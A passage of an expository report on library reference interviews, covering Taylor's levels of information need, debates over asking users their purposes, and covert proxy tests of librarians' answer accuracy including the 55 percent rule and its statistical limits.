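# The gap between what users ask and what they need, in library reference research and in tests of AI assistants

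## How an information need becomes a question

Reference librarians answer library users' questions at a desk, by telephone, by email and in online chat. The questions range from a single date to the literature for a dissertation. Brown (2008), in *The Reference Interview*, describes the basic task as translating the user's question into one that the library's resources can answer. But the first thing a user says, the opening question, can differ from the need, which is what the user is trying to find out or get done, whether or not they put it into words. Librarians therefore ask questions of their own, and they call this exchange the reference interview. A librarian who answers the opening question without checking whether it expresses the need takes the question at face value.

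The advice to draw users out is nearly as old as library reference service. Nolen (2010), in *Reforming or Rejecting the Reference Desk*, traces it to Samuel Green, who in 1876 wanted librarians to coax anxious visitors to "say freely what they want". From the late 1960s, researchers checked what staff did by posing as ordinary users. This report calls that method a covert test, though the library literature calls it unobtrusive testing. Staff gave correct answers about 55 percent of the time, a figure that Morgenstern (2009), in *Journal Article Review*, takes from the library researcher Joan Durrance. AI assistants now face a similar choice when someone types a request. They can answer it as typed or first find out what the person is after.

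Some questions at the desk need no interview. Bidwell (2007), in *Voices from the Other Side*, a study of New Zealand library users, separates reference questions, which require staff to use or recommend a source of information, from directional ones, such as the way to the photocopier. Bidwell counts an exchange as an interview if the librarian asks the user at least one question about the need. The guidelines of the American Reference and User Services Association set a higher standard, dividing the encounter into five stages, which Brown lists as approachability, interest, listening and inquiring, searching, and follow-up. In the last stage, the librarian asks whether the user got what they needed. Staff make an unmonitored referral when they hand over a call number or point to a shelf and never check whether the source helped.

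### Taylor's four levels

*Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968) gives the best-known account of how a need turns into an opening question. Robert Taylor, a library director, had done the work for it at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania. He started from the observation that library users, unlike most people explaining something to a stranger, have to describe something they do not know. He treated the user's question as a description of an area of doubt, which may change as the conversation or the search goes on, and thought it a mistake to treat the question as a command to fetch an item.

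He distinguished four levels, and warned that they shade into one another:

1. The visceral need (Q1) is the actual, unexpressed need. It may amount to a vague dissatisfaction, and the person probably cannot put it into words.
2. The conscious need (Q2) is a mental description of an ill-defined area of indecision. Spoken aloud, it would ramble. People at this stage often talk to a colleague in the hope that the ambiguities will clear up.
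3. The formalized need (Q3) is a rational statement of the question in concrete terms. The person may or may not be thinking yet about what the library holds.
4. The compromised need (Q4) is the question as the user presents it to the library, recast to fit what the user expects its files to deliver.

In one of Taylor's cases, a request for a copy of *Aviation Week* turned into a broad company proposal on commercial aviation. Taylor does not record the conversation, but the steps might have gone like this. Someone at the company senses that it knows too little about a market it wants to enter (Q1). He thinks about airlines, aircraft and competitors without much order (Q2). With effort, he could say that he needs the facts on commercial aviation that a proposal would have to contain (Q3). At the desk, he asks for *Aviation Week* (Q4). Each step makes the question more precise, but the last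 leaves out the proposal. A librarian who simply fetched the magazine would have answered the request without finding out what the company needed.

Users reshape their questions partly because libraries store information in packages. They try to name a book, report or table that might help, though they know little about how the files work. Their questions also depend on how they see the librarian. "For most people, I am the information system," one librarian told Taylor, and people address a system differently from a colleague. When users accept the librarian as a colleague, usually because the librarian knows the subject, the conversation can start from an earlier, less tidy version of the question.

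Embarrassment also plays a part. Taylor observed that users tend to ask very specific questions, as if ashamed to show their ignorance. One of his librarians said that school, public and college libraries had taught people they had to drag things out of a library. Explaining what the files contain helps a user who has misjudged them. A user who is afraid of looking foolish may already know that he has asked for the wrong thing, so the librarian's manner matters more for him.

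### The five filters

The librarian tries to work backward from the compromised question to the formalized need, and possibly to the conscious one, and then turns what has emerged into one or more new questions that can be answered from the files. Taylor found five kinds of information, which he called filters, that librarians pick out of the conversation. They come up roughly in the order below, though a single remark may cover several.

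The first is the subject. A user of one technical library said he was interested in "contact terminals". The librarian, who had experience in radio engineering, suggested spring terminals and then soldered ones. The user rejected both, and the librarian finally arrived at a wrapped kind of binding post. If conversation does not settle the subject, the librarian may do a short search, bring back a few items and ask whether they are the sort of thing the user had in mind.

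Taylor thought the second filter, the user's objective and motivation, was probably the most critical, and most of his interviewees agreed. In their examples, a request for an address from a directory became a search on molds, and someone who wanted to verify that a certain place existed turned out to need information on rat repellents. Learning why the person asked revealed that need, which research on the place itself would not have done. Taylor explained that people often cannot define what they want but can discuss why they need it.

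The next factor is the user's personal background: their position in the organization, previous dealings with the library, and knowledge of the field. Difficulties often arose when someone such as a vice president sent a competent researcher who did not know why the information was needed. The librarian then had to find a way to bring the vice president into the conversation without belittling the researcher.

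At the fourth filter, the relation between the inquiry and the organization of the files, the librarian acts as a translator. One interviewee compared the negotiation to a game of chess in which only the librarian knows the rules. Another said that staff redefine the problem to match the search strategy. Taylor remarked that this statement, taken literally, could redefine librarianship. It is also worrying because the user has already adjusted the need once to fit the library. If the librarian adjusts it again to suit the sources he happens to know, the result may be further from the need than the user's original question was, so holding an interview does not establish that it went well.

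The last filter is the kind of answer the user will accept. If a person needs something in thirty minutes, that deadline largely determines the form of the answer and how many questions the librarian can ask. Someone asking about a field outside their own may want a review article rather than a full search. These expectations change during the conversation as the user learns what the library can do.

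Taylor also thought a machine might be able to help with three of the filters, namely the subject, the type of answer and the translation into library terms, but probably not yet with the other two. But he thought ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated conversation, could at least ask users what they intended to do with the information. He expected the question to be of some use even if the program could do little with the reply, because it would force users to define and limit their inquiry.

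### What Taylor had to go on

Taylor based the levels and filters on little evidence, and he was open about it. He taped interviews of sixty to ninety minutes with "a number of professionals", all special librarians or information specialists, who serve a company or research organization. He chose them because their users bring substantive questions and judge the answers critically, and because these librarians cannot find the material without understanding the question. He left out public and academic librarians, whose educational duties and staffing limit how they respond. His account therefore describes the setting where reference interviews matter most and where staff often know their users personally. It is unclear whether it also applies to a busy public desk.

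It also contains no frequencies. Taylor wrote that quantitative data on the process did not exist, and he offered "inquirers seldom ask at first for what they want" as a truism that every reference librarian would recognize. It may be one, but people remember the man with the rats and have no reason to remember the man who asked for *Aviation Week* and simply read it. The interviews establish that large gaps between question and need occur and suggest how they arise, but they cannot be used to estimate the share of users who have one.

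Taylor's second source was a class of about twenty undergraduates at Lehigh, each of whom wrote up a search for something they wanted to know. All of them asked someone else for guidance at some point. One student first asked how a particular Philco amplifier worked inside a particular memory unit, ran out of sources, and then asked how to analyze such amplifiers in general. The case shows how the available material can reshape a question. It is weaker evidence that people change their questions unprompted, because the instructions had told students that their question, and their standard for an acceptable answer, might change as they searched. Taylor called the exercise open-ended and uncontrolled, and said that every filter still needed data and testing.

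### Asking about the situation

Much of Taylor's account seems to describe a need that already exists but is partly lost when the user states it at the desk. Around 1980, the information scientist Nicholas Belkin went further, arguing that people look for information because they recognize an "anomalous state of knowledge", a gap or conflict in what they know about some situation. To specify exactly what would resolve it, they would need the knowledge they lack. For example, a patient who does not know which diseases cause a symptom cannot ask for the literature on the right disease.

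If Belkin is right, users may have no correct question in mind for a skilful interviewer to extract, but they can describe their problem. Belkin therefore argued that a computer retrieval system should work from that description, since a query assumes that the user can already specify the solution. Taylor's librarians had learned from experience to do much the same when they asked users about their reasons, and Belkin offered an argument for why this should work.

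The form of the librarian's questions matters. A closed question offers a fixed set of replies, often just yes or no, while an open question leaves the reply to the user. Radford and Connaway (2007), in *Are We Getting Warmer?*, quote two standard definitions. King (1972) distinguishes the two types by whether "yes" or "no" could be an answer, and Brenda Dervin and Patricia Dewdney (1986) call open questions "invitations to talk". The paper's own example of an open question is "How are you hoping to use this information?"

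Closed questions are useful when the librarian needs only a yes or no, as when Brown asks a student looking for a particular book whether he has checked the catalog. But closed questions asked too early put the librarian's guesses in place of the user's need. ARL's *SPEC Kit 296*, which collects guidance from research libraries, gives the example of a librarian who asks whether the user would like photographs or textual documents about student athletes. Some users will pick one of the two even if neither is what they need. That conversation would still count as an interview under Bidwell's threshold.

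Open questions also have a weakness, because the reply can go anywhere. Dervin and Dewdney (1986), in *Neutral questioning*, proposed a more directed kind. A neutral question is about one of three things: the situation the user is in, the gap he faces in understanding or dealing with it, or the use he expects to make of the answer. A librarian who has just been asked for *Aviation Week* might say "What are you working on?", then "What would you like to know about it?", then "What will you do with what you find?" The user answers in his own words. Lin (2010), in *Neutral Questioning*, points out that the librarian still controls the conversation by keeping it to those topics. The method suits Belkin's user because he never has to name the information he is missing.

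Librarians often hear that they should not ask a user "Why do you want it?" In *Asking Why Questions in the Reference Interview*, Dewdney and Michell (1997) attribute the problem to the ambiguity of "why", drawing on speech act theory, which studies what people do by saying things. A librarian may be asking for details that would help the search, but the user can hear a demand to justify the request, as though access to the material depended on having a good enough reason. The user may then reply unhelpfully or with open hostility. Dewdney and Michell suggest either asking a neutral question or giving the context first, for instance by explaining that the library has several kinds of material on the topic and that knowing the purpose will help to choose among them. Both approaches let the librarian ask about the purpose without leaving the user to guess why it matters.

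### The case for taking users at their word

Patrick Wilson objected in the journal *RQ* in 1986 that librarians have no business asking users about their purposes, an objection that better phrasing does not answer. Wilson had a doctorate in philosophy and had worked as a reference librarian before he taught at Berkeley's library school. His "face value rule", which Morgenstern quotes, begins "information requested is information wanted", and allows an interview only to clarify how the user has formulated the request. He contrasted it with a "purpose rule", under which the librarian assumes that a user who requests a source wants what it should reveal, for some further purpose. Wilson thought librarians should ask about that purpose only when they had special reason to suspect that the user did not know the sources. He argued that users may have good reasons to keep their purposes to themselves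 and may resent a librarian who insists on hearing them.

Wilson's rule is milder than its name suggests, because a librarian who follows it still asks what a muddled request means. Wilson rejects the advice of one of Taylor's interviewees to always suspect that a user's request is probably not what he really wants. Robert Hauptman, a librarian who wrote on professional ethics, went further in his 1987 essay "The Myth of the Reference Interview". He argued that most users ask for what they want, and that the profession had built an elaborate doctrine on the few who do not.

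Wilson's wider view of librarians gives his rule some support. White's encyclopedia entry *Patrick Wilson* explains Wilson's distinction between a consultant, who knows the content of a literature and can advise someone on how best to achieve their goals, and an aid, who knows the catalogs and indexes and works from the user's specific instructions. Wilson thought most librarians were closer to the aid. A consultant who learns that the magazine is for a business proposal can say which three reports to read first, but an aid may have little use for that information, in which case the user has given up some privacy for little benefit. Taylor's special librarians, some of them trained in the subjects they served, were closer to consultants, which may be why asking about purpose helped them so much.

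Catherine Ross, a Canadian researcher on reference work, took the opposing view in 2003, arguing that almost every encounter should include an interview. Morgenstern reports her reasoning that about 40 percent of users do not say exactly what they need when they ask, and that a short interview saves the time staff would otherwise spend finding material the user did not want. Morgenstern agrees with Ross and cites the 55 percent figure in support. But a low rate of correct answers is by itself weak evidence that staff interviewed too little, because they can understand a question completely and still look in the wrong book.

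A librarian's question saves time on average when *pL* is greater than *c*, where *c* is the time the question takes, *p* is the chance that it uncovers a need the librarian would otherwise have missed, and *L* is the time lost to an answer that misses that need. If the question takes thirty seconds and *p* is 0.4, asking saves time when a wrong answer wastes more than 75 seconds, as nearly any wasted trip to the shelves does. If *p* is 0.05, the wrong answer has to waste more than ten minutes. Ross and Hauptman disagree mostly about *p*, which observation can settle. The formula does not cover Wilson's point about privacy, since a person asking about bankruptcy or a sexually transmitted disease may prefer a worse answer to a conversation.

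### Three different gaps

A question can differ from the need behind it in at least three ways, and each requires something different from a librarian. Part of the disagreement comes from treating them all as the same.

The user's question may be vague. Brown's example is a request for "information on breast cancer", which could come from a biology graduate student, a high school student writing a paper, a woman who has just been diagnosed, or an official who wants survival rates and costs. Any competent librarian can see from the wording that the request is incomplete, and Wilson's rule permits the librarian to ask for the missing detail. The user will hardly mind being asked, because the librarian cannot proceed without it.

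The question may instead be clear but rest on a wrong guess about what would help. Brown imagines a high school student who asks for the current issue of *Time*. He may be writing about the war in Iraq and assume the magazine will have what he needs, though his teacher may not accept it as a source. Or he may have heard about some articles on exercise and health that actually appeared in *Newsweek* three months earlier. This is Taylor's compromised need, and it is the hardest gap to notice because a precise request gives the librarian no cue to ask more. Taking the request at face value also does the most harm here, since the student leaves with the magazine but without the information he needs. Wilson's exception for users who do not know the sources covers this case in principle, but the librarian seldom has reason to suspect a wrong guess until after asking.

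In the third case, the question is clear and right, but the user hasn't stated its purpose. An engineer who reads *Aviation Week* every Friday asks for this week's issue without saying why, and nothing goes wrong. Sometimes knowing the reason would allow a better answer. For example, a person who asks for a train time would be glad to hear about a strike. Often, though, it would change nothing. Wilson and Hauptman's arguments are strongest here, and a librarian who probes takes up the user's time and tries their patience for little or no benefit.

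One way to tell the second case from the third is to ask whether the user would still have made the same request knowing what the librarian knows about the sources. The engineer would have, but the student would not. The user's motive is a separate matter, since different motives can lead to the same request. Brown notes that the student may trust *Time*, may hope that browsing will lead him somewhere, may be unable to say what he is after, or may know that it is the wrong source and fear looking stupid.

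That sameness is a problem for researchers who study the desk from outside. They can recognize a vague question from a recording, but they can recognize a wrong guess only if the real need comes out later in the conversation, which it usually does not when staff answer the question as asked. The student with the wrong magazine and the engineer with the right one both say thank you and leave, and the two encounters are identical on tape. To tell them apart, a researcher has to ask the user what they needed or invent the need beforehand.

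## Covert tests with fixed factual questions

In 1967 Terence Crowley, a doctoral student, began the first covert tests of library reference service to find out whether librarians gave correct information on current events. He already knew the answers to his questions, so he could check what the staff said. He drew on *Unobtrusive Measures*, a 1966 book in which Eugene Webb and his colleagues collected ways of studying people without their noticing. Thomas Childers, who soon ran a similar study, described how the tests began in a paper in Allen's collection *Evaluation of Public Services and Public Services Personnel* (1991).

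Many of those methods involve no deception. In one of Webb's examples, researchers judged how much hospital doctors told their patients by counting library loans of books on the patients' illnesses. Any measurement that its subjects do not notice is an unobtrusive evaluation, even if it uses only existing records. A covert test also requires a proxy, a trained person who poses as a user. The disguise guards against reactivity, the change in people's behavior when they know or suspect they are being tested. Childers assumed that librarians who knew about a test would try harder than usual. In 1990 the father of a Lockerbie airliner bombing victim relied on the same reasoning when he carried a fake bomb through an airport checkpoint to see whether the guards were prepared.

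Crowley and Childers published their two studies in 1971 as *Information Service in Public Libraries*. Staff correctly answered 36 percent of Crowley's questions and 54 percent of Childers's. Crowley had included questions on current events, which put staff without up-to-date sources at a disadvantage. Most early tests took place by telephone, so the researchers could judge only the final answer. Managers and librarians wanted to know why the scores were low, and later researchers sent proxies in person to watch how staff arrived at their answers. By 1990 Childers could draw on more than sixty covert studies.

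### How a covert test works

Researchers begin with questions whose answers they know. In *Evaluating Reference Service in a Large Academic Library*, Elzy, Nourie and colleagues (1991) describe how they chose questions for a test at Illinois State University's Milner Library in April 1989. They gathered hundreds of candidates from reference textbooks, earlier studies and their own experience. They looked up about 150 of these in the library and discarded any that they could not answer from the collection or that library users seldom asked, which left 58. One was who was secretary of state when Sumner Welles was his assistant. Another, closer to a research question, was a request for articles about the short story "The Lottery". Since the library held an answer to every question, they could attribute a failure to the librarian rather than to a gap in the collection.

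Working librarians may then check that the questions resemble those they receive. James Rettig, a librarian who also contributed to Allen's collection, credits several researchers with doing this. They include Marcia Myers and Jassim Jirjees, who ran the first covert tests in academic libraries, and Peter Hernon and Charles McClure, whose work became the most widely known. At Illinois State, two of the researchers worked in the library themselves.

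The Illinois State researchers could not advertise for proxies without giving the test away, so they turned mainly to students who had applied for jobs in the library. They paid twenty undergraduates $75 each to take part. They explained the project to the students as a group, then met each one separately to go over the questions and prepare a cover story in case a librarian conducted a long interview. The students did not know the answers. Hernon and McClure kept their proxies more passive than many real users would be. Whitlatch (1989), in *Unobtrusive Studies and the Quality of Academic Library Reference Services*, explains that these proxies neither suggested sources nor encouraged referrals. If a librarian pointed to a book without offering to look in it, the proxy pretended to examine it for a while, then came back for help.

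Asking the questions takes careful scheduling. At Illinois State, the students had to ask each of 19 librarians ten questions, for a total of 190 test incidents. They found particular librarians by the nameplates on their desks, but some desks had no nameplate, and some librarians were sick or on vacation. The researchers spread the visits over five floors and different times of day so that staff would not start to recognize the students. At the request of the library's director, the researchers had told staff in January that a test would take place sometime in the coming year, so the librarians knew that they might be talking to a proxy, though not when.

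Immediately after each encounter, the proxy filled in a form with the answer, its source, the minutes spent and ratings of the librarian's manner. The researchers later checked and scored every answer. Even a simple fact needs a scoring rule. For the postal abbreviation for Alaska, Childers says, a researcher has to decide whether the librarian must specify two capital letters with no space or punctuation, or whether "a, k" will do. He recommended giving staff the benefit of the doubt, but admitted that a generous score may differ from the user's own view of the answer.

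Some librarians objected to covert testing because it invaded their privacy and took up their time with needs that did not exist. By 1990 Childers thought these complaints had become less common. He noted the argument that paid professionals who serve the public give up some of their privacy at work.

### Hernon and McClure's 55 percent rule

Hernon and McClure published their best-known test in *Library Journal* in 1986. Tewell (2010) reviews it in detail in *Accurate Answers to Reference Queries May Be Provided Less Frequently Than Expected*. Hernon and McClure chose 26 libraries in the western, southern and midwestern United States, one public and one academic in each city. All belonged to a federal program that supplied about 1,400 libraries with government publications. The researchers drew their questions from those publications so that every library would have the means to answer them.

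The 15 questions were either factual, such as a request for a statistic, or bibliographic, such as a request for a publication's details. At each library, graduate students in library science from Arizona and Oklahoma put seven of them to general reference librarians and eight to government documents librarians. The students made 390 inquiries over four months.

Staff answered 241 of them correctly under the study's scoring rule, a correct-answer rate of 62 percent. The documents librarians scored 65 percent and the general reference librarians 59 percent. Specialist knowledge may explain the gap, but so may the questions, which differed between the two groups. Tewell also points out that the proxies approached whoever they took to be the librarian, so some answers may have come from support staff.

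The average interview and search lasted between three and five minutes, whatever the question. Staff produced two-thirds of their correct answers within three minutes and 89 percent within five. They referred the proxy elsewhere in only 17 percent of encounters. The librarians may have given up too soon. At Illinois State, Elzy and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10) between the minutes a librarian spent and the accuracy of the result. But hard questions tend to take longer and to be answered less accurately, which could hide any benefit from the extra minutes, so neither study shows whether more time would help.

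Hernon and McClure derived two rules from their own results and those of earlier covert tests. The earlier tests had mostly found that librarians answered between 50 and 62 percent of questions correctly, and Hernon and McClure's own 1986 result was at the top of that range. The "five-minute answer rule" holds that librarians spend no more than five minutes on most factual and bibliographic questions. The "55 percent rule" holds that they answer about 55 percent of such questions correctly. Dudak's *The Myth of Half Right Reference* instead traces the 55 percent figure to the correct-answer rate in a Maryland study that Gers and Seward published in 1985. The two accounts are compatible, since Hernon and McClure could have coined the name for a number that other researchers had already found.

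They asked whether reference service deserved so much staff and money if trained professionals could answer no more than 60 percent of factual questions. Librarians responded "first with shock, then with denial", in the words of a later review that Tewell quotes.

The figure changed little when libraries began to answer questions online. In *An unobtrusive evaluation of online real time library reference services*, Kaske and Arnold (2002) put 12 questions by both chat and e-mail to a random sample of 36 libraries, as Nilsen (2004) recounts in *The Library Visit Study*. Staff answered 54.8 percent correctly by chat and 59.8 percent by e-mail. Librarians may do better by e-mail because they have more time to answer, but a 60-point lead on just one of the 12 questions would be enough to produce the difference.

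The low scores also do not seem to result from staff making less effort when they think nobody is checking. Benham and Powell (1987), in *Success in Answering Reference Questions*, report two studies in which librarians knew about the test and still scored in the same range. Terry Weech and Herbert Goldhor put identical questions to libraries openly and covertly, and found that scores were only slightly lower when the test was covert.

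### What counts as a correct answer

Besides giving a right or wrong answer, a librarian can lead the user to a book that contains the answer, point to it across the room, give half of the answer or send the user to another floor. Researchers have to decide how much credit to give each of these responses. The Maryland and Illinois State researchers scored them differently, as the nearest equivalents on their two scales show.

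| What the librarian did | Maryland (level 1 is best, 10 worst) | Illinois State (15 points is best, 0 worst) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the correct answer | 1 with a source, 2 without | 15 |
| Led or directed the user to a source with the answer | 3 | 11 to 14 |
| Gave part of the answer | 4 with a source, 5 without | 9 |
| Gave useful directions within the library | 6 | 8 to 10 |
| Gave directions within the library that did not help | 7 | 3 |
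| Gave no answer and no directions | 10 | 5 |
| Gave an incorrect answer | 9 | 0 |

The Illinois State researchers ranked wrong answers lowest because they thought a wrong answer was worse than none. The Maryland researchers ranked a wrong answer one level above offering nothing. They also distinguished answers with a source from answers without one, while the Illinois State score depended on whether the librarian accompanied the user to the source and whether the user then had to search through several sources. Childers thought these differences were too large to be explained by one study being in public libraries and the other in an academic library. He concluded that the researchers had different ideas of what reference service should deliver.

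The choice of a passing mark matters even more than the order of the outcomes, because the library at Illinois State could use the same forms to report that it had failed most of its users or served two-thirds of them. Librarians gave a complete and correct answer in 58 of the 190 incidents, or 30.5 percent. If leading, directing or specifically referring the student to the answer also counts as success, the rate is 58 percent. It rises to 64 percent if appropriate referrals to the catalog or another floor are included, and to 67 percent if partial answers are included as well.

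Dudak does the same with the Maryland results, for which questions were asked 2,400 times. Gers and Seward counted only the two levels for a correct answer and got 55 percent. Dudak also counts sources that contain the answer, successful directions within the library and referrals outside it, and gets 80.7 percent. She argues that librarians now see it as their job to teach people how to find information. Many of the librarians made a similar objection when the Illinois State researchers presented their results. The researchers had deliberately taken the student's short-term view, assuming that most students would rather have the answer than a lesson in finding it.

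Dudak's figure is hard to accept in full, because 7.3 points of it come from external directions, which may have been unmonitored referrals. Even users directed to the right source may not find the answer. Elzy and colleagues cite research by Charles Bunge in which users got a correct answer 47 percent of the time when a busy librarian only directed them to appropriate sources, 59 percent when a busy librarian helped with the search, and 65 percent when the librarian helped and wasn't busy. Partial credit for directions is reasonable, but full credit assumes that the user will find the answer alone.

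The scoring rules also bear on a disagreement about how librarians fail. Childers wrote that staff gave relatively few wrong answers. Their main failing was to turn the question away, for instance by saying that the book was out or that the library did not answer that kind of question. Hernon and McClure found the opposite. Whitlatch gives the counts for their 149 failures:

- Staff gave wrong data in 96 cases (64 percent).
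- They said they did not know, and made no referral, in 30 cases (20 percent).
- They wrongly claimed that the library did not own a suitable source in 23 cases (15 percent).

By this count, about a quarter of all 390 inquiries ended in wrong information. Other tests agree better with Childers. Outright wrong answers made up about 5 percent of the incidents at Illinois State and 6 percent of the inquiries in Maryland. Agosto and Anderton (2007), in *Whatever Happened to "Always Cite the Source?"*, cite Paskoff's telephone test of 51 health sciences libraries, in which only 3.6 percent of answers were wrong. Another 7.8 percent of Paskoff's inquiries received no answer, and 25.2 percent received a referral to another agency.

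The treatment of referrals may explain part of the conflict. The library staff in Hernon and McClure's study made referrals in about 66 encounters, but the study divides all 149 failures into three kinds, none of which is referral. The researchers must have counted the referrals as successes or put them under one of those three kinds. Questions about government publications may also be unusually easy to get wrong, since a librarian can find a plausible statistic in the wrong table or the wrong year. A user who gets a wrong figure will probably use it, whereas one who is turned away knows he still needs an answer.

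### How much fifteen questions can show

Hernon and McClure's 62 percent is a less precise estimate than 390 askings would usually give, because they used only 15 questions, each of them 26 times, and some questions are much harder than others. At Illinois State, students asked one question six times and the librarians earned the full 15 points every time. Another question, asked five times, earned an average of 5.8. When one library misses a hard question, the next will probably miss it too, so asking it again adds less information than asking a new one.

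The following calculation is the author's own and gives an idea of the size of the problem. If all 390 askings were independent, the usual 95 percent margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 390) ≈ 0.048,

or about 5 points either way. To allow for the repeated questions, let *ρ* stand for how alike the results are when different libraries receive the same question. It is 0 if the choice of question makes no difference and 1 if every library succeeds or fails on the same questions. With *m* askings of each question, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*). Hernon and McClure did not report *ρ*. If it was 0.2, the factor is √(1 + 25 × 0.2) = √6, or about 2.4, and the margin becomes about 12 points. The 390 askings are then worth only as much as 65 independent ones, and the rate for questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 74 percent. If *ρ* was 0.1,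 the margin is about 9 points.

Testing more libraries would hardly have narrowed the margin. Under the same assumption of 0.2, sending the 15 questions to all 1,400 libraries in the federal program would still leave a margin of 11 points. The researchers would have needed more questions to narrow it much further. The smaller margin of 5 points applies only to predicting how libraries would do on the same 15 questions.

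If margins are this wide, it is odd that so many studies, each with its own short list of questions, reported scores between 50 and 62 percent. The library researcher Andrew Hubbertz offered an explanation in 2005, summarized by Agosto and Anderton, that researchers commonly drop questions that nearly every library answers or almost none does. The remaining questions are of medium difficulty, so scores fall near the middle. On this view, the 55 percent rule mostly results from how researchers choose their questions.

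Tests with unusually easy or hard questions support him. Agosto and Anderton telephoned the 25 largest public library systems in the United States and Canada and asked each five questions, including the date of Valentine's Day and the population of Montana. Staff answered 117 of the 125 correctly, or 93.6 percent. Partin asked rural public libraries fairly easy questions, such as what a nautical mile is, and got correct answers 81 percent of the time. Dilevko and Dolan asked 21 Canadian public libraries about matters in the news, including whether it was legal to sell a certain gasoline additive, and got correct answers only 34.2 percent of the time, even counting successful referrals. The librarians may have differed in skill, but hardly enough to explain a range of nearly 60 points.

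According to Tewell, Hubbertz concluded that covert tests are better suited to comparing and ranking libraries than to judging the quality of a service. Similarly, a mark of 55 percent on a school exam means little unless we know how others did on the same paper. Such comparisons require giving everyone the same questions, and Hubbertz criticized Hernon and McClure for not doing so. The test at Illinois State has the same problem. Individual librarians' average scores ranged from 7.1 to 13.9 out of 15, but each librarian received only ten questions, partly matched to the subjects on his or her floor, so some of the apparent differences in skill may be due to luck.

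### From factual questions to reference work in general

Hernon and McClure's suggestion that libraries reconsider their spending on reference service assumes that results for factual questions also apply to the rest of reference work. Childers, who had helped invent this method of testing, had doubts about that assumption. In 1987 he estimated that short, factual, unambiguous questions made up about one-eighth of the demand at a public library's reference desk. The rest included requests for reading advice, long bibliographies and help with searching.

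The estimate of an eighth may be too low. In his later paper, Childers compared it with two actual counts. Diane M. Brown found in 1985 that 54 percent of the questions a public library received by telephone were short-answer questions, and Caroline Heiber put the share at 48 percent of walk-in questions in 1966. The share greatly affects what the tests can show. If staff answer 55 percent of factual questions correctly, their rate for all questions could be anywhere from 7 to 94 percent if factual questions are an eighth of the total, but only from about 28 to 78 percent if they are half.

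In Whitlatch's study, librarians at five academic libraries in northern California asked the user in every fifth reference encounter to fill in a questionnaire, and completed one themselves. Whitlatch received both questionnaires for 257 encounters. Only 11.3 percent of the questions were requests for specific facts, and another 18.0 percent concerned particular publications. In the other 70.7 percent, users asked for material on a subject or for help in using the library's sources. Hernon and McClure tested both factual and bibliographic questions, so their tests correspond to the first two groups, or about 29 percent of the questions. Whitlatch's libraries had volunteered and knew about the study, but this is unlikely to have changed what their users came to ask.

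Hernon and McClure regarded factual and bibliographic questions as two of the easier types, so they expected librarians who struggled with them to do worse on the rest. Whitlatch's librarians, however, rated factual questions as less similar to others they answered, less familiar in subject and more dependent on sources they seldom used. Whitlatch suggested that library catalogs, which lead people to whole books on broad subjects, are poorly suited to finding a single fact.

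The users' reports give Hernon and McClure more support on this point. Among people with factual questions, 78.6 percent said they had found everything they needed, compared with 70.5 percent for bibliographic questions and 62.6 percent for subject and instructional ones. But only 4.1 percent of users with subject questions found nothing, compared with 10.7 percent of those with factual questions. So the type that looks easier depends on whether partial success counts. The factual group was also small, with only 28 users, and users had no way to notice a wrong answer, the failure that Hernon and McClure found most often.

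Overall, 66 percent of Whitlatch's users said they had found what they needed. The share fell to 57 percent when only those who were also very highly satisfied were counted. These figures resemble the results of the covert tests only by coincidence, because the studies measured different things. A user who leaves happily with a wrong date is a success by Whitlatch's measure but a failure by Hernon and McClure's. The reverse may be true of a user who gets a correct answer that turns out to be of no use.

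She also argued that passive proxies make librarians look worse than they are. Real users give clues about why they are asking, and they can say when an answer misses the point. In her data, users who told the librarian how well the question was being answered also tended to report better results. The correlation does not prove that their comments helped, since people may talk more when things are going well. But forbidding proxies to prompt the librarian removes one ordinary way of correcting mistakes.

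Hernon and McClure replied later in 1989 that a covert test examines only certain aspects of reference service, and that factual and bibliographic questions obviously do not represent everything people ask. They also complained that Whitlatch had given no evidence that her own data were reliable. This was only partly fair, because she had reported consistency statistics for her rating scales, though not for the single question about success. The two sides were closer on the main issue than they sounded. Once Hernon and McClure accepted that their questions covered only part of the work, the 55 percent rule could still be evidence that a library handled facts poorly, but no longer that reference service as a whole was wrong about half the time.

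An alternative is to study real users' questions. In California, researchers took a random sample of questions that libraries had referred to the state's top-level reference service and gave them, with the answers, to a national panel of reference experts. Such a sample includes the hard and ambiguous questions that test writers leave out, but experts may disagree about whether an answer to an ambiguous question is good.

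John Richardson also used a representative sample of real questions. *Assessment of Student Learning from Reference Service* (Gremmels and Lehmann, 2007) reports that his 2002 study put accuracy at 90 percent. He counted a recommendation of a source or a search strategy as a response, so the figure measures how often librarians sent people in the right direction, not how often users ended up with a correct answer. Bunge's results show how much these rates can differ. Richardson's figure must be higher than the usual 55 percent partly because his questions were more ordinary and partly because his rule was more generous. Since he changed both at once, we can't tell from the two figures how much each contributed.

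### Questions that leave nothing to find out

The fixed questions have another limitation, because the same features that make the results more consistent also remove the need for a reference interview. This would be true even if the questions were a perfect sample of the facts people ask for. Childers explained that researchers preferred fixed questions because every proxy can ask a short, unambiguous question in roughly the same way, the librarian has little reason to seek clarification, and the researchers can agree beforehand on the answer.

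In Taylor's terms, the researchers write the question as the user would present it at the desk, with no other need behind it. A proxy who asks who was secretary of state when Sumner Welles was his assistant wants only the name Cordell Hull, so the librarian is right to answer the question as asked. If two librarians know the reference books equally well, one who always asks what the information is for will earn the same score as one who never does, and the interviews will only have taken up time.

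The interview might matter with a real user. A student could ask the same question because she is writing a paper on American policy in Latin America and hopes the name will lead her to a book. The librarian who asked about her purpose could take her to the right shelf, while the colleague would send her away with a name. Both would get full marks under the answer key. The cover stories at Illinois State helped students keep up the disguise if a librarian asked questions, but they do not solve this problem, because the correct answer stayed the same whatever the librarian learned.

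Childers noted that several studies had found that librarians asked too little to discover the underlying question. A proxy can observe that a librarian asked nothing, but when the opening question is already complete, the librarian loses no points for this and may even be showing good judgment. This is another reason the 55 percent figure lends little support to Morgenstern's case for more interviews. A library could answer every fixed question correctly and still fail every student who asks for *Time* when the article they need is in *Newsweek*.

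## Covert tests in which the first question hides the real need

To test whether librarians uncover the real need in a reference interview, some researchers wrote staged questions. In a staged question, the proxy opens with a vague or misleading request and reveals the real need only if the librarian asks. Because the researchers invented the need, they know whether the librarian found it.

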